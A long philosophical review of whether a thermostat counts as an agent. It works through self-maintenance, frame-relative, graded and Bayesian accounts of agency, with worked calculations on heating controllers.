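A thermostat's parts don't keep each other in existence. A thermostat left in a drawer for years will still have its metal strip, dial and switch. These parts form one thing because a manufacturer put them in one case and people use them for one purpose. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that people give an artifact its identity, while a living thing has its own. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off from its surroundings, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end.

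But the definition refers to processes, not parts, and the example room comes close to meeting it. Heating, heat loss and switching all depend on one another. If we disconnect the heater, the room cools to 0 °C, stops losing heat, and never triggers the switch again. If we disconnect the thermostat, the heater stays off. With perfect insulation, the room would stay at 21 °C and the heater would never come back on. On a literal reading, the whole heated room could count as an individual, which is surely not intended.

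The thermostat also does fairly well on interactional asymmetry. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed a soaring bird as passive because the wind supplies its energy. Barandiaran and colleagues reject energy as the test, because a gliding bird uses small movements to steer much larger forces. They look instead for a system that changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. In simplified form:

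- dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E), where S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment
- Δp = H(S), where p is a condition that shapes F and G, and the system changes it at certain times.

A diver who jumps off a cliff changes the condition p, and gravity produces most of the motion that follows. The on-off thermostat changes p when it switches the heater's power from 0 to 6 kW, because the room then follows a different equation. A proportional controller never seems to do this, because its power of 2(20 − T) is just another term in the room's equation. It would be strange if this difference made the cruder controller the better candidate for agency. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the person who builds the model often decides what counts as changing a condition and what counts as ordinary interaction.

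The thermostat fails most clearly on normativity, because an agent must benefit or suffer from what it does in a way that affects its continued activity. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to obey the law of gravity, a thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 °C, but only by the occupants' standard. The thermostat is no worse off in a room at 5 °C, and would keep the room at that temperature if someone turned the dial down.

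Powers also discounted the setpoint because it comes from outside, but on this view, letting the thermostat choose its own setpoint wouldn't be enough. A thermostat that lowers its setpoint when nobody is home still has nothing to lose. Some who exclude thermostats don't object to goals that come from outside. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* has a category of "delegated agents", but it classes the thermostat as a mere "delegated system" because the thermostat only compares the temperature with the setpoint.

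### Producing one's own means of control

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that persistence and a tendency to return to a preferred state are too permissive as tests of agency, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behavior. They apply this criticism to Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition as well. This is a little unfair, since that definition also requires a system to sustain itself.

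Their own account does exclude the heating cycle in the example room. A system is autonomous, in their sense, only if it produces and maintains the structures that channel its processes. Here those structures include the metal strip, the wiring and the walls, and the heating cycle maintains none of them.

On this view, an agent must also anticipate possible futures and adjust how it deals with its environment accordingly, using means of sensing and control that it produces itself. Someone else specifies a thermostat's sensor, its switch, the quantity it controls and what counts as success. A controller that uses model predictive control can anticipate a cold night, but engineers supplied its model and thermometer, so it doesn't meet the self-production requirement. For similar reasons, López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count a language model on its own as an agent, though they allow that it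 could become part of a larger system that maintains itself.

They also suggest ways to measure these differences. One proposed index is the share of the parts connecting sensing to action, weighted by importance, that the system itself produces or maintains. A thermostat scores zero, however well it controls the room's temperature. A second measure is how well sensing predicts later action and action predicts later sensing. An engineered controller could score highly on this one, so they treat no single measure as sufficient. They describe the whole set as preliminary.

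Their simplest test is to interrupt something the system supposedly maintains and see whether the system restores or replaces it. A thermostat does not repair or replace its bimetallic strip when the strip breaks.

### Control from within

Other researchers agree that an agent's guidance must come from inside it but don't require the agent to maintain itself. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat agents as a subset of goal-directed systems. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain goal-directedness as a larger field guiding a smaller thing inside it. For example, a homing torpedo that drifts off course is still within a ship's sound field, which can guide it back.

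On this theory, even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed, but it has negligible agency because the field that guides it is external. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers who move away from a beach. A current carries one out, while the other swims out to get away from noisy children. The second swimmer acts as an agent because the wants that direct the swimming are states of the swimmer's own brain.

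Agency in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't require life. A hurricane has a little, because its rotating winds direct the smaller eye within them. A bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because the gradient takes over some of the control. Babcock and McShea accept this result, although the bacterium that stays outside "ultimately starves". An account based on self-maintenance would probably imply the opposite, since swimming doesn't help maintain the bacterium unless it leads to food.

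How much agency we find in a thermostat depends on what we count as part of the system. The air in the room surrounds the thermostat and guides its switching from outside, so the thermostat alone is goal-directed but has almost no agency. The heated room as a whole has a little agency, because the air is inside it and directs one of its smaller parts, much as a hurricane's winds direct its eye. Babcock and McShea say that everything changes at the boundary of the individual, but admit that this boundary can be hard to find.

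### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that this kind of difficulty affects every condition for agency. They adapt the 2009 conditions into four by separating having a goal from adapting to pursue it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice the observer must make. Together these choices form a reference frame, and on their view a system is an agent only relative to such a frame.

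The first choice is the boundary. A thermostat allows at least three:

| What counts as the system | What it does | What is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The switch on the wall | opens and closes a contact | the heater and the room |
| The switch and the heater | supplies 0 or 6 kW of heat | the room |
| The whole house | draws electricity and loses heat | the outdoors and the power grid |

With the last boundary, the temperature the thermostat controls is part of the system's internal state. Abel and colleagues borrow another example from the physicist Niels Bohr, who observed that a stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

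The second choice concerns the source of action. If a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, we more naturally trace the action to the ball and its operator than to the wall. For a thermostat, the answer seems to depend on which causes we include. If we consider only the temperature and the heater, the cold turns on the heat. If we add the dial, the occupant who set it is arguably the source. Abel and colleagues base this part of their case on *Discovering Agents*, which acknowledges that its results depend on the choice of variables. This evidence is indirect, because that paper tests whether a policy adapts, which is not quite the same as whether a system originates its actions.

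The third choice is what counts as a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a system's rewards from its behavior, has the same loophole that Jørgensen and colleagues dealt with, because a reward of zero for every outcome fits any behavior. We need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to exclude such goals.

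Disturbances can narrow the choice here too. If the broken thermostat leaves the heater stuck at 4 kW, the room cools during a cold spell, which is good evidence that the thermostat doesn't aim at 20 °C. But someone could still say its goal is to deliver 4 kW, and no experiment on the heater will show that this isn't a real goal.

The fourth choice is whether to count any change in output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule that produces the output. The same choice came up in the debate over *Discovering Agents*.

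These examples show that a verdict on agency requires some prior choices, but not that those choices are arbitrary, which Abel and colleagues also claim. In physics, observers with different reference frames can reconcile their measurements by converting between frames. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion for agency. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's intentional stance might help by favoring the frame that predicts best.

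### Whether self-maintenance fixes the frame

A defender of the 2009 account can reply that a self-maintaining system itself determines some of these choices. Barandiaran and colleagues say its network of interdependent processes provides an "objective criterion" for what belongs to an individual. Abel and colleagues adapt the three conditions but don't discuss this network, which was meant to explain how one system could meet all three. López-Díaz and Gershenson concede that an investigator must choose what to observe, over what period and within what boundary. They treat the chosen boundary as a hypothesis that experiments can support or weaken.

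We can test the reply on a thermostat that heats its own battery compartment. Suppose the thermostat, its battery and a small electric heater are in a box outdoors at 0 °C. A solar panel charges the battery. The battery powers everything in the box but stops working below 5 °C. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. The battery depends on the heater, the heater on the thermostat, and the thermostat on the battery. If the box has a time constant of one hour and the heater breaks, the battery fails within about 80 minutes and the thermostat stops working.

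The criterion gives a reasonable boundary here. The battery's output, the heating and the switching belong to the network because each depends on the others. Sunlight is outside the network because the sun shines whether or not the box is warm.

The device also has something like a norm of its own, because a setting of 2 °C is bad for it even if nobody cares whether the box stays warm. At that setting, the battery fails once the box cools below 5 °C, so the heater never comes on. An ordinary thermostat on mains power could hold a room at 2 °C indefinitely.

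But the thermostat follows a setpoint of 20 °C rather than that norm, and 20 °C happens to be warm enough. If the battery aged and needed more warmth, the thermostat would still hold the box at 20 °C until the battery failed. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole, acts as an external constraint. In their example of a bacterium, swimming depends on metabolism. They leave open how to classify living behavior that doesn't depend on the rest of the organism, such as a reflex.

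The device also keeps itself running but doesn't maintain its parts. After it shuts down, someone could warm the box by hand and restart it, whereas a bacterium that has starved and fallen apart can't be restarted. By López-Díaz and Gershenson's standard, the device isn't autonomous, because it can't replace a broken strip or a worn-out battery. Whether it maintains itself therefore depends on whether we mean its processes or its parts, and on whether we watch it for a day or for twenty years.

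Self-maintenance narrows the choice of frame but doesn't remove it. The reply works well for a bacterium, whose boundary is much the same whether we draw it by processes or by parts. An ordinary thermostat doesn't depend on the temperature it controls, so its survival gives no reason to draw the boundary around the switch rather than the whole house. A defender of self-maintenance will conclude from this that the thermostat is not an agent. Abel and colleagues could answer that using self-maintenance as the test is itself a choice of frame.

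That frame makes sense for asking whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, but it is poor for predicting what a system will steer towards. The torpedo in the 1943 paper persistently seeks its target and corrects its course, but it destroys itself if it succeeds.

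## The view that agency comes in degrees

Requirements such as search, learning and self-maintenance all draw a line somewhere between the thermostat and a person. Many researchers prefer not to draw one, and think a thermostat may have a little agency, a bacterium more and a person a great deal. On their view, we should ask how much agency a system has, or what kind, instead of whether it is an agent.

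### The argument from small steps

Engineers can gradually turn a simple controller into a planner by extending how far ahead it predicts. Suppose that a model predictive controller (MPC) has to warm the example room from 16 °C to 20 °C by 7:00, with a heavy penalty for missing the deadline. If it predicts only one minute ahead, it starts heating at 6:59, much like a thermostat on a timer. The room reaches 17.3 °C by 7:00 if the controller predicts half an hour ahead, 18.5 °C if it predicts an hour ahead, and 19.6 °C if it predicts an hour and a half ahead. Each extra minute makes the room about 0.04 °C warmer at 7:00, and it is hard to believe that any one of those minutes turns the controller into an agent.

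The biologist Michael Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, makes the same argument about minds. He finds it implausible that parents without real cognition ever had offspring with it, or that an embryo suddenly acquires preferences. Bioengineers can also combine living brain cells with robots, in principle in any proportion. Levin asks how many living cells a robot would need to have real cognition, and answers that no number marks the threshold because "there is no such line", or at least nobody has proposed a convincing one.

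The argument shows that an exact line would be arbitrary. As with Dennett's series of thermostats, it doesn't show that the simplest member has any of the quality in question. Even on a smooth scale, having none of a quality can differ importantly from having a little. In the room with the bad window, an adaptive controller might correct half of the remaining error in its heat-loss figure each day, or only a thousandth. At the slower rate, it would take almost two years to correct half the original error, and the occupants couldn't tell it from a fixed controller, even though a fixed controller would never correct any of the error.

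Other researchers accept levels of agency but think the steps between them are large. In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor the results. Tomasello traces four kinds of agency among our ancestors, starting with goal-directed agency in early vertebrates. Early mammals added intentional agency, early apes rational agency, and early humans agency that they shared with each other. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (Tomasello, 2025) calls such stages "qualitatively distinct". OpenEvo's outline of Tomasello's model starts below the first stage, with animate actors that are not agents. An on-off thermostat has feedback and a goal but only one way to pursue it, so it probably falls short of the first stage too.

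A scale or a set of levels keeps information that is lost in a yes-or-no verdict, which puts the on-off thermostat in the same class as either a stone or a person. How much information a scale keeps depends on what it measures. People who say that agency comes in degrees may mean that it is one quantity, that it is a profile of several quantities, or that "agent" is a vague word for a cluster of traits.

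### Agency as one quantity

Levin proposes an "axis of persuadability", which orders systems by the methods that work best for changing their behavior. We have to rewire a clock to change what it does, but we can change a thermostat's setpoint without knowing how the device will reach it. We can train an animal with rewards, and we can give a person reasons. Levin holds that experiments should decide where a system belongs, by showing which approach gives the most prediction and control for the least effort. Someone who places a system too high on the axis attributes "hopes and dreams to thermostats" without predicting their behavior any better.

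MPC seems to belong next to the on-off thermostat on this axis, because we influence both by changing numbers such as the setpoint or, for MPC, the price of electricity. The axis therefore doesn't reflect the fact that MPC plans six hours ahead. Levin would probably accept this, since he says the degree of cognition is "not a single parameter". Babcock and McShea, who measure agency by how much of a system's guidance is internal, come closer to treating it as one quantity.

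Different single scales can also rank the same systems differently. *Mind Everywhere*, a later statement of Levin's framework, adopts the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. By that measure, the thermostat that can close a window, raise a blind or turn on a heater ranks above MPC, which can only use the heater, but the two rank equally on the axis of persuadability.

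Even a scale with only three steps can be hard to apply. Kagan and colleagues sort systems by how they process information:

- Class I systems have no memory and don't change the information qualitatively, so someone who knew the system could work back from its output to its input.
- Class II systems have memory and can transform the input irreversibly, but always by the same rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule in the light of what they have done. Only these can be agents, though not all of them need be.

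They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is another name for on-off control. The thermostat in the example room fits Class II better because it stores whether the heater is on, and knowing that the heater is running isn't enough to work out the exact temperature. Both classes are below the cut-off for agency, so the thermostat doesn't count as an agent in either one. An adaptive controller would reach Class III.

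### Agency as a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and efficacy is the capacity to affect the environment. Goal complexity depends on how many steps and subgoals a goal involves, and generality on how many kinds of task the system can do. They don't score any thermostats, but their definitions suggest these scores for three of the controllers in the example room:

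| Controller | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptive controller | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MPC with a fixed model | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three get a 3 for efficacy because they have a limited effect on a physical environment, and a 1 for generality because they do only one job. The on-off thermostat gets a 1 for autonomy, the level for a system that automates a single task. The adaptive controller also keeps its own heat-loss figure accurate, which MPC with a fixed model leaves to an engineer, so it gets a 2. MPC gets a 2 for goal complexity because it pursues its goal through a longer sequence of actions. (One could count scheduling as a second automated task and raise MPC's autonomy to 2, but that would reward the same ability twice.)

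Both of the more advanced controllers rank above the on-off thermostat, since each scores higher on one dimension and no lower on the others. Ranking them against each other requires weights. If a level of autonomy is worth a points and a level of goal complexity is worth c points, the adaptive controller scores a − c points more than MPC, so it ranks higher if autonomy matters more and lower if goal complexity does. The right weights depend on what we want to know. For example, MPC is better prepared for a sudden cold night, while the adaptive controller is better prepared for a leaking window.

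Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the levels on each dimension are ordered but their definitions don't make a step on one dimension equal to a step on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, scores of 3, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 7, the same as the adaptive controller and MPC. AlphaGo has lower efficacy than the on-off thermostat because it acts only within a game, so even these two can't be ranked without weights.

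A profile also depends on the choice of dimensions. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three for agents built on large language models: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how independently it operates, and how persistently it pursues its goals. An on-off thermostat would score very high on the first two, since it never changes its preference and can run all winter without human intervention. It would score lower on persistence, which includes trying new strategies when the old ones fail.

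*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores AI systems on seven dimensions, once for when they are working on a user's task and once for when they are idle. It averages each set of scores but calls the profile of separate scores "the meaningful output". This priority seems right for the controllers in the example room, because an average would hide the difference between one that learns and one that plans.

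### "Agent" as a word for a cluster of traits

Someone who uses a profile still has to say which dimensions make up agency. On a cluster account, there may be no fixed list. Things we call agents tend to sense, pursue goals, learn and plan. No particular trait is required, but we apply the word "agent" more readily to things that have more of them.

The online essay *We are confused about agency* supports a view of this kind by comparing agency with biological life. Living things share general principles, such as evolution, and many mechanisms, but they vary enormously. The essay suggests that agency is similar and that we shouldn't expect one elegant theory of agents with limited resources. One reader replied that flaws in an existing theory usually point to a better one. Another objected that biologists before Darwin could also have listed many facts about life while lacking the most important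 concept. These replies are a good reason to keep looking for a theory, but they don't show that one exists.

Cluster accounts also need a typical case, and philosophers usually choose an adult human. *Why people are atypical agents* argues for starting with simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects. People would then be agents only "by extension", as countries and companies are. A thermostat is more like an insect than a person, so starting with insects moves it nearer to the center of the cluster.

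A cluster word like "agent" works best when the traits usually occur together, as they do in animals. Engineers can build controllers that have only some of the traits, such as model predictive control with a fixed model, which plans but does not learn, and the self-correcting timer, which learns but does not plan. This explains why people who agree that dogs are agents and stones are not still disagree about controllers. On a cluster account, "a very weak agent" and "not an agent" could both be acceptable descriptions of a thermostat.

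### A minimum first and a profile afterwards

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* combines a threshold with a profile. To be an agent at all, a system must have five features, at least in part:

- standing intent, meaning commitments that last
- perception of its situation
- significance appraisal, meaning an assessment of how much the situation matters
- selection of behavior within constraints
- feedback with revision.

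The paper then scores each of a wider set of features as 1 if the system has it fully, ½ if partly and 0 if not at all. The thermostat scores 22% on the nine features that all forms of agency share, which is equivalent to having two of them fully.

The thermostat isn't an agent on this account because it has no significance appraisal. Even partial credit requires a system to draw on something beyond its current input, such as memories or predicted consequences, and to weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. The thermostat does neither, since it only compares a temperature with a stored limit. It meets the requirement of feedback with revision only in part, because what it senses never changes how it responds next time.

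A high score on other features can't make up for a missing required one. The paper gives 61% to mixed-initiative interaction, an approach to designing software that decides when to interrupt its user. A system with only the features of that approach wouldn't be an agent, because it would lack constrained selection. An older approach that gives software beliefs, desires and intentions scores only 44% but meets the minimum. This rule is reasonable if the five features work only in combination, just as a thermometer and a heater can't regulate a room's temperature unless they are connected.

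The minimum is harder to apply to controllers slightly more complex than the thermostat. A controller with integral action keeps a running total of past errors and gives a graded response. It is debatable whether this amounts to weighing how much the cold matters. If it does, and if the changing total counts as revision, adding integral action could turn a thermostat into an agent. Model predictive control (MPC) is a stronger candidate for significance appraisal because it predicts the results of different actions and scores each one.

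A small difference can therefore still decide whether a system counts as an agent, now at the threshold between "absent" and "partial". In its examples, the paper counts a chat assistant with memory and tools as an agent but not a chatbot without memory, though their scores differ only by half a point for significance appraisal. The paper recommends that scorers flag such close calls.

### Low scores, zeros and cut-offs

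If everything has some agency, we may learn nothing by calling a thermostat slightly agentic. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets aside a broad sense of "agent-like" that would cover thermostats, cells and even memories.

A scale doesn't have to include everything, however. Levin denies that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because that idea predicts nothing that thermodynamics doesn't. *The Road to Wanting*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly excludes a rock that simply rolls downhill. But if an object kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, we would start to say that it behaved as if it wanted to reach the bottom. The page counts the thermostat among the simplest mechanisms that do something "wantlike". These exclusions keep the scale meaningful, but they bring back a dividing line between things with minimal agency and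 things with none.

A thermostat could score above zero on every dimension of an agency profile without being even slightly an agent, just as a man of 150 cm has a height without being slightly tall. This distinction matters if agency brings responsibility or moral standing. If a thermostat had a millionth of a person's moral standing, a few million thermostats might together outweigh a person, which hardly anyone would accept.

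Legislators and engineers need cut-offs because a rule either applies to a system or doesn't, but they can set these cut-offs without deciding what counts as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that the Society of Automotive Engineers divides driving automation into six levels. At level 3, a driver must be ready to take control, while at level 4 no driver needs to be, under specified conditions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that periodic review may be enough for AI systems at their first level of autonomy, while systems at their fourth level may need continuous monitoring and a way to override them. Each of these cut-offs uses a single dimension and serves a practical purpose.

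### The comparison with temperature

Defenders of the view that agency comes in degrees can compare it to temperature, which is continuous but has many useful thresholds. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 °C, although nothing special happens to the air at that point. Calling an object hot is informative even though every object has a temperature. Defenders can similarly argue that differences in agency are real even if there is no natural line, and that people can choose cut-offs to suit their purposes.

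The comparison with temperature fails in one important way, because temperature is a single quantity. We can rank any two objects by temperature by putting them in contact, since heat flows from the hotter to the colder. We have no similar test for whether the adaptive controller or the model predictive controller has more agency. Degrees of temperature are also equal steps, whereas levels of autonomy and goal complexity have no common unit.

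Water cooled in small steps still freezes at a particular temperature, so a quantity that varies by degrees can have a natural threshold. Researchers have yet to find such a threshold for agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest measuring a system's impact by how much its actions can influence what it later senses, on a scale from 0 to 1 that they divide into thirds. They give no reason to expect a sudden change at one third. If researchers found that systems abruptly behave differently above a certain level of some such quantity, they would have a better reason to draw a line there than anyone now has to draw one just above or just below the thermostat.

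## Whether "agent" or "device" is the better description of a thermostat

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent, given a record of its behavior. This differs from a scale of agency, which measures how much agency a system has. They turn Dennett's intentional stance into a hypothesis that competes with a mechanical one, and compare the two using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence.

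"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" uses "device" for anything that isn't an agent. Describing a thermostat as a device means giving a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if the temperature is below the setpoint, heat". Describing it as an agent means giving a goal, such as "keep the temperature near the setpoint", and the observer has to work out which outputs would achieve it.

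### The calculation

Let x be the record of a system's inputs and y the record of its outputs. Each possible device d gives the outputs some probability d(y | x), and an agent with goal u gives them some probability π_u(y | x). The observer doesn't know which device or goal is the right one, so the method averages over all of them, with weights w that add up to 1 in each family:

- **devices:** M_d = sum of w_d × d(y | x)
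- **agents:** M_g = sum of w_u × π_u(y | x)

If agents and devices start with equal chances, Bayes' rule gives

- P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

An agent in this calculation can make mistakes. It takes the best action for its goal except at some error rate, and the method averages over every error rate from 0 to 1. When there are two actions and only one is best, an agent that was right a times and wrong b times gets the probability

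- a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

In the paper's experiments, a device description applies the same expression separately to each situation the device can be in, then multiplies the results. Here a and b are the number of times the device took each action in that situation. A device description therefore has an error rate to fit for every situation, while an agent description has only one.

### Paths through a grid

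Orseau and colleagues tested the method by steering a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device rules depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. This gives 24 situations and, with four possible moves in each, about 280 trillion error-free rules. The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon.

The device and agent columns below give the negative logarithm of each family's probability. Lower numbers are better, and each one-point drop means the probability is about 2.7 times higher.

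| Path | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Straight ahead, turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

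The roundabout path to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the balloon was hard to reach. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only if agents can switch goals. If they can't, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device description is better.

The four goals didn't include avoiding walls, so the method couldn't test whether the triangle that turns at walls could be described as wanting to avoid them. The method also compares only the two families, which is a problem for the random path. Guessing each move with probability ¼ would score 138.6, better than either family, so the 0.92 for "device" only means that the device description fit less badly than the agent description.

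### The thermostat and the Go program

Orseau and colleagues discuss the stone, the thermostat and the game-playing computer only informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

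Their game-playing computer is AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that picks a move from the current board position. It plays Go well without the search that the full program adds. It is as purely reactive as a thermostat, but describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. By this standard, "agent" can be a much better description than "device" even for a system that does not search, plan or learn while it runs.

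One can make "simple" exact by giving each ℓ-bit description a weight of 2^(−ℓ). If the rule and the goal predict equally well and the goal is three bits shorter, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of "agent". However, a device description can be any computer program, including one that contains a goal and a planner. The shortest device description of AlphaGo's network is then longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner.

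Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, which counts heavily against a device program that plans. But the planning agents do is not penalized, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the length penalty for goals. If a thermostat's rule and goal were each ten bits long and took almost no time to compute, doubling the penalty would change the odds from even to about 1,000 to 1 against "agent" without any change in the thermostat.

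### Ten observations of a thermostat

To apply the formulas to the thermostat in the example room, suppose an experimenter cools its sensor to 18 °C five times and warms it to 22 °C five times. The thermostat turns the heater on every time the sensor is cold and off every time it is warm.

For the devices, each of the two situations contributes 5! × 0! / 6! = 1/6, so the probability of the record is 1/36, or 0.0278. For the agents, suppose there are three equally likely goals:

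| Goal | Best policy | Right actions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 20 °C | heat only when cold | 10 of 10 | 1/11 |
| As warm as possible | always heat | 5 of 10 | 1/2,772 |
| As cool as possible | never heat | 5 of 10 | 1/2,772 |

The average is 0.0305, so the probability of "agent" is 0.0305 / (0.0305 + 0.0278), or 0.52. After 100 such observations, half cold and half warm, the figures are 1/2,601 for the devices and about 1/303 for the agents, and the probability of "agent" rises to 0.90. With n observations, the odds in favor of "agent" are roughly n to 12, so they grow without limit as n increases.

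The growing support for the agent description comes from the number of error rates in each family of models, not from evidence that the thermostat has a goal. The device family has separate error rates for cold and warm, so the thermostat's reliability has to be estimated for each condition, while the agent family uses a single error rate for both.

We can remove this advantage by describing the devices differently. There are only four error-free rules: heat when cold, heat when warm, always heat and never heat. If the four rules share a single error rate, as the goals do, the probability of "agent" is 0.40 after ten observations and stays there with further observations. It is below one half because the observations fit both "heat when cold" with an error rate near 0 and "heat when warm" with an error rate near 1.

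Other reasonable choices give other answers:

| Devices | Goals | After 10 observations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error rates | three | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Four rules, one error rate | three | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same, with all error rates below one half | three | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Four rules, one error rate | the three, plus "stay away from 20 °C" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, each goal recommends exactly the same actions as one of the rules, so no observation can favor either family.

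The experimenter also avoided temperatures inside the switching band. If we instead record one normal cycle, with 60 minutes of heating and 30 of cooling, and let the device rules depend on the last action, as in the grid, this record has a probability of 1/7,200 under the device rules. An agent trying to stay as close as possible to 20 °C would switch at about 20 °C, so the thermostat takes that agent's best action only about half the time. With the original three goals, the probability of "agent" is practically zero. It rises to 0.95 if we add a fourth goal that also takes into account the wear from switching, so that switching at 19 and 21 °C is best.

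All of these figures follow correctly from the formulas, so the disagreement is about which hypotheses to include and how to weight them. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on these choices, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's background knowledge. The evidence about the triangle that goes straight to a balloon is strong enough that modest changes to the hypotheses or their weights don't alter the conclusion, but the answer for the thermostat depends on which hypotheses are chosen.

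### Small sets of behavior and accidental success

*Discovering Agents* makes two objections to this approach. The first is that when a system has only a few possible behaviors, no goal can describe its policy more briefly than stating the policy directly. This is true of the thermostat, because naming one of four rules takes only two bits, and describing the rule by a goal could hardly be shorter.

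The other objection, illustrated by the rock that blocks a pipe, is that a test of actual behavior can mistake accidental success for agency. A thermostat whose contacts have welded together raises the same problem. It heats in all ten observations, which is perfect behavior for an agent whose goal is to make the room as warm as possible. With separate error rates and the original three goals, its probability of being an agent is 0.69, compared with 0.52 for the working thermostat. Part of the difference arises because the goal "as cool as possible" also fits the broken thermostat's behavior, with an error rate near 1. If we keep the agents' error rates below one half, both thermostats get about 0.69.

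As long as it is 0 °C outside, a record of the thermostat's normal cycle also looks the same as that of a timer that runs the heater for an hour and then turns it off for half an hour. For such reasons, Kenton and colleagues prefer to test whether a policy adapts.

Other researchers doubt that comparing predictions is the right test. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead checks whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can observe only part of its situation.) But consistency is easy to achieve if we look only at behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* reports a proof that every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some problem made up of a goal and beliefs. We can always say that the system believes any other behavior would make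 success impossible.

The paper calls this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to identify agents by their behavior, including that of Orseau and colleagues. Their weights, which favor shorter goals, partly address the problem. The trivial goal for AlphaGo's network would have to list its move in every position, making it far longer than "win at Go". But the thermostat's trivial goal, "heat when cold and not when warm, or fail", is about as short as "hold 20 °C", so the weights can't rule it out.

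*Formalising the intentional stance 1* concedes that its framework can't yet rank one interpretation above another. The paper still defends including thermostats, arguing that a theory should explain in what sense they behave like agents even if they lack something true agents have.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead of with a device. They first choose a candidate goal, expressed as a utility for each outcome. For each level of success, they then find the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system beyond its goal and its competence. For a single decision, this policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. They pick the β that best predicts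 the system's actual choices and calculate

- the average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions), added up over all decisions.

Suppose a mouse goes towards some cheese 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time. The best prediction scores −0.50 and a coin toss scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

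The thermostat in the ten observations scores the same 0.69 per decision for the goal of holding 20 °C. The result is no longer close, because a coin toss is much easier to beat than a lookup table. A thermostat that made the uniquely best choice every minute for a day would score 998, far more than the mouse's total, so totals are worth comparing only between systems that make similar numbers of decisions.

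The measure gives these results for some variations on the thermostat:

- **Its wire to the heater is cut:** It scores 0, because it can't affect the room.
- **The goal is to stay between 0 and 30 °C:** It scores 0 when it is 0 °C outside, because the room would stay in that range whatever the thermostat did.
- **Its contacts are welded together:** It scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of making the room as warm as possible.
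- **It is wired backwards:** It scores 0.69 per decision for holding 20 °C, because consistently doing the worst thing is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently doing the best.

MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the last score negative. Replacing the heater with a cooler would then take an ordinary thermostat from 0.69 to −0.69, which would show that it doesn't adapt. They suggest that measuring systems under such changes may separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

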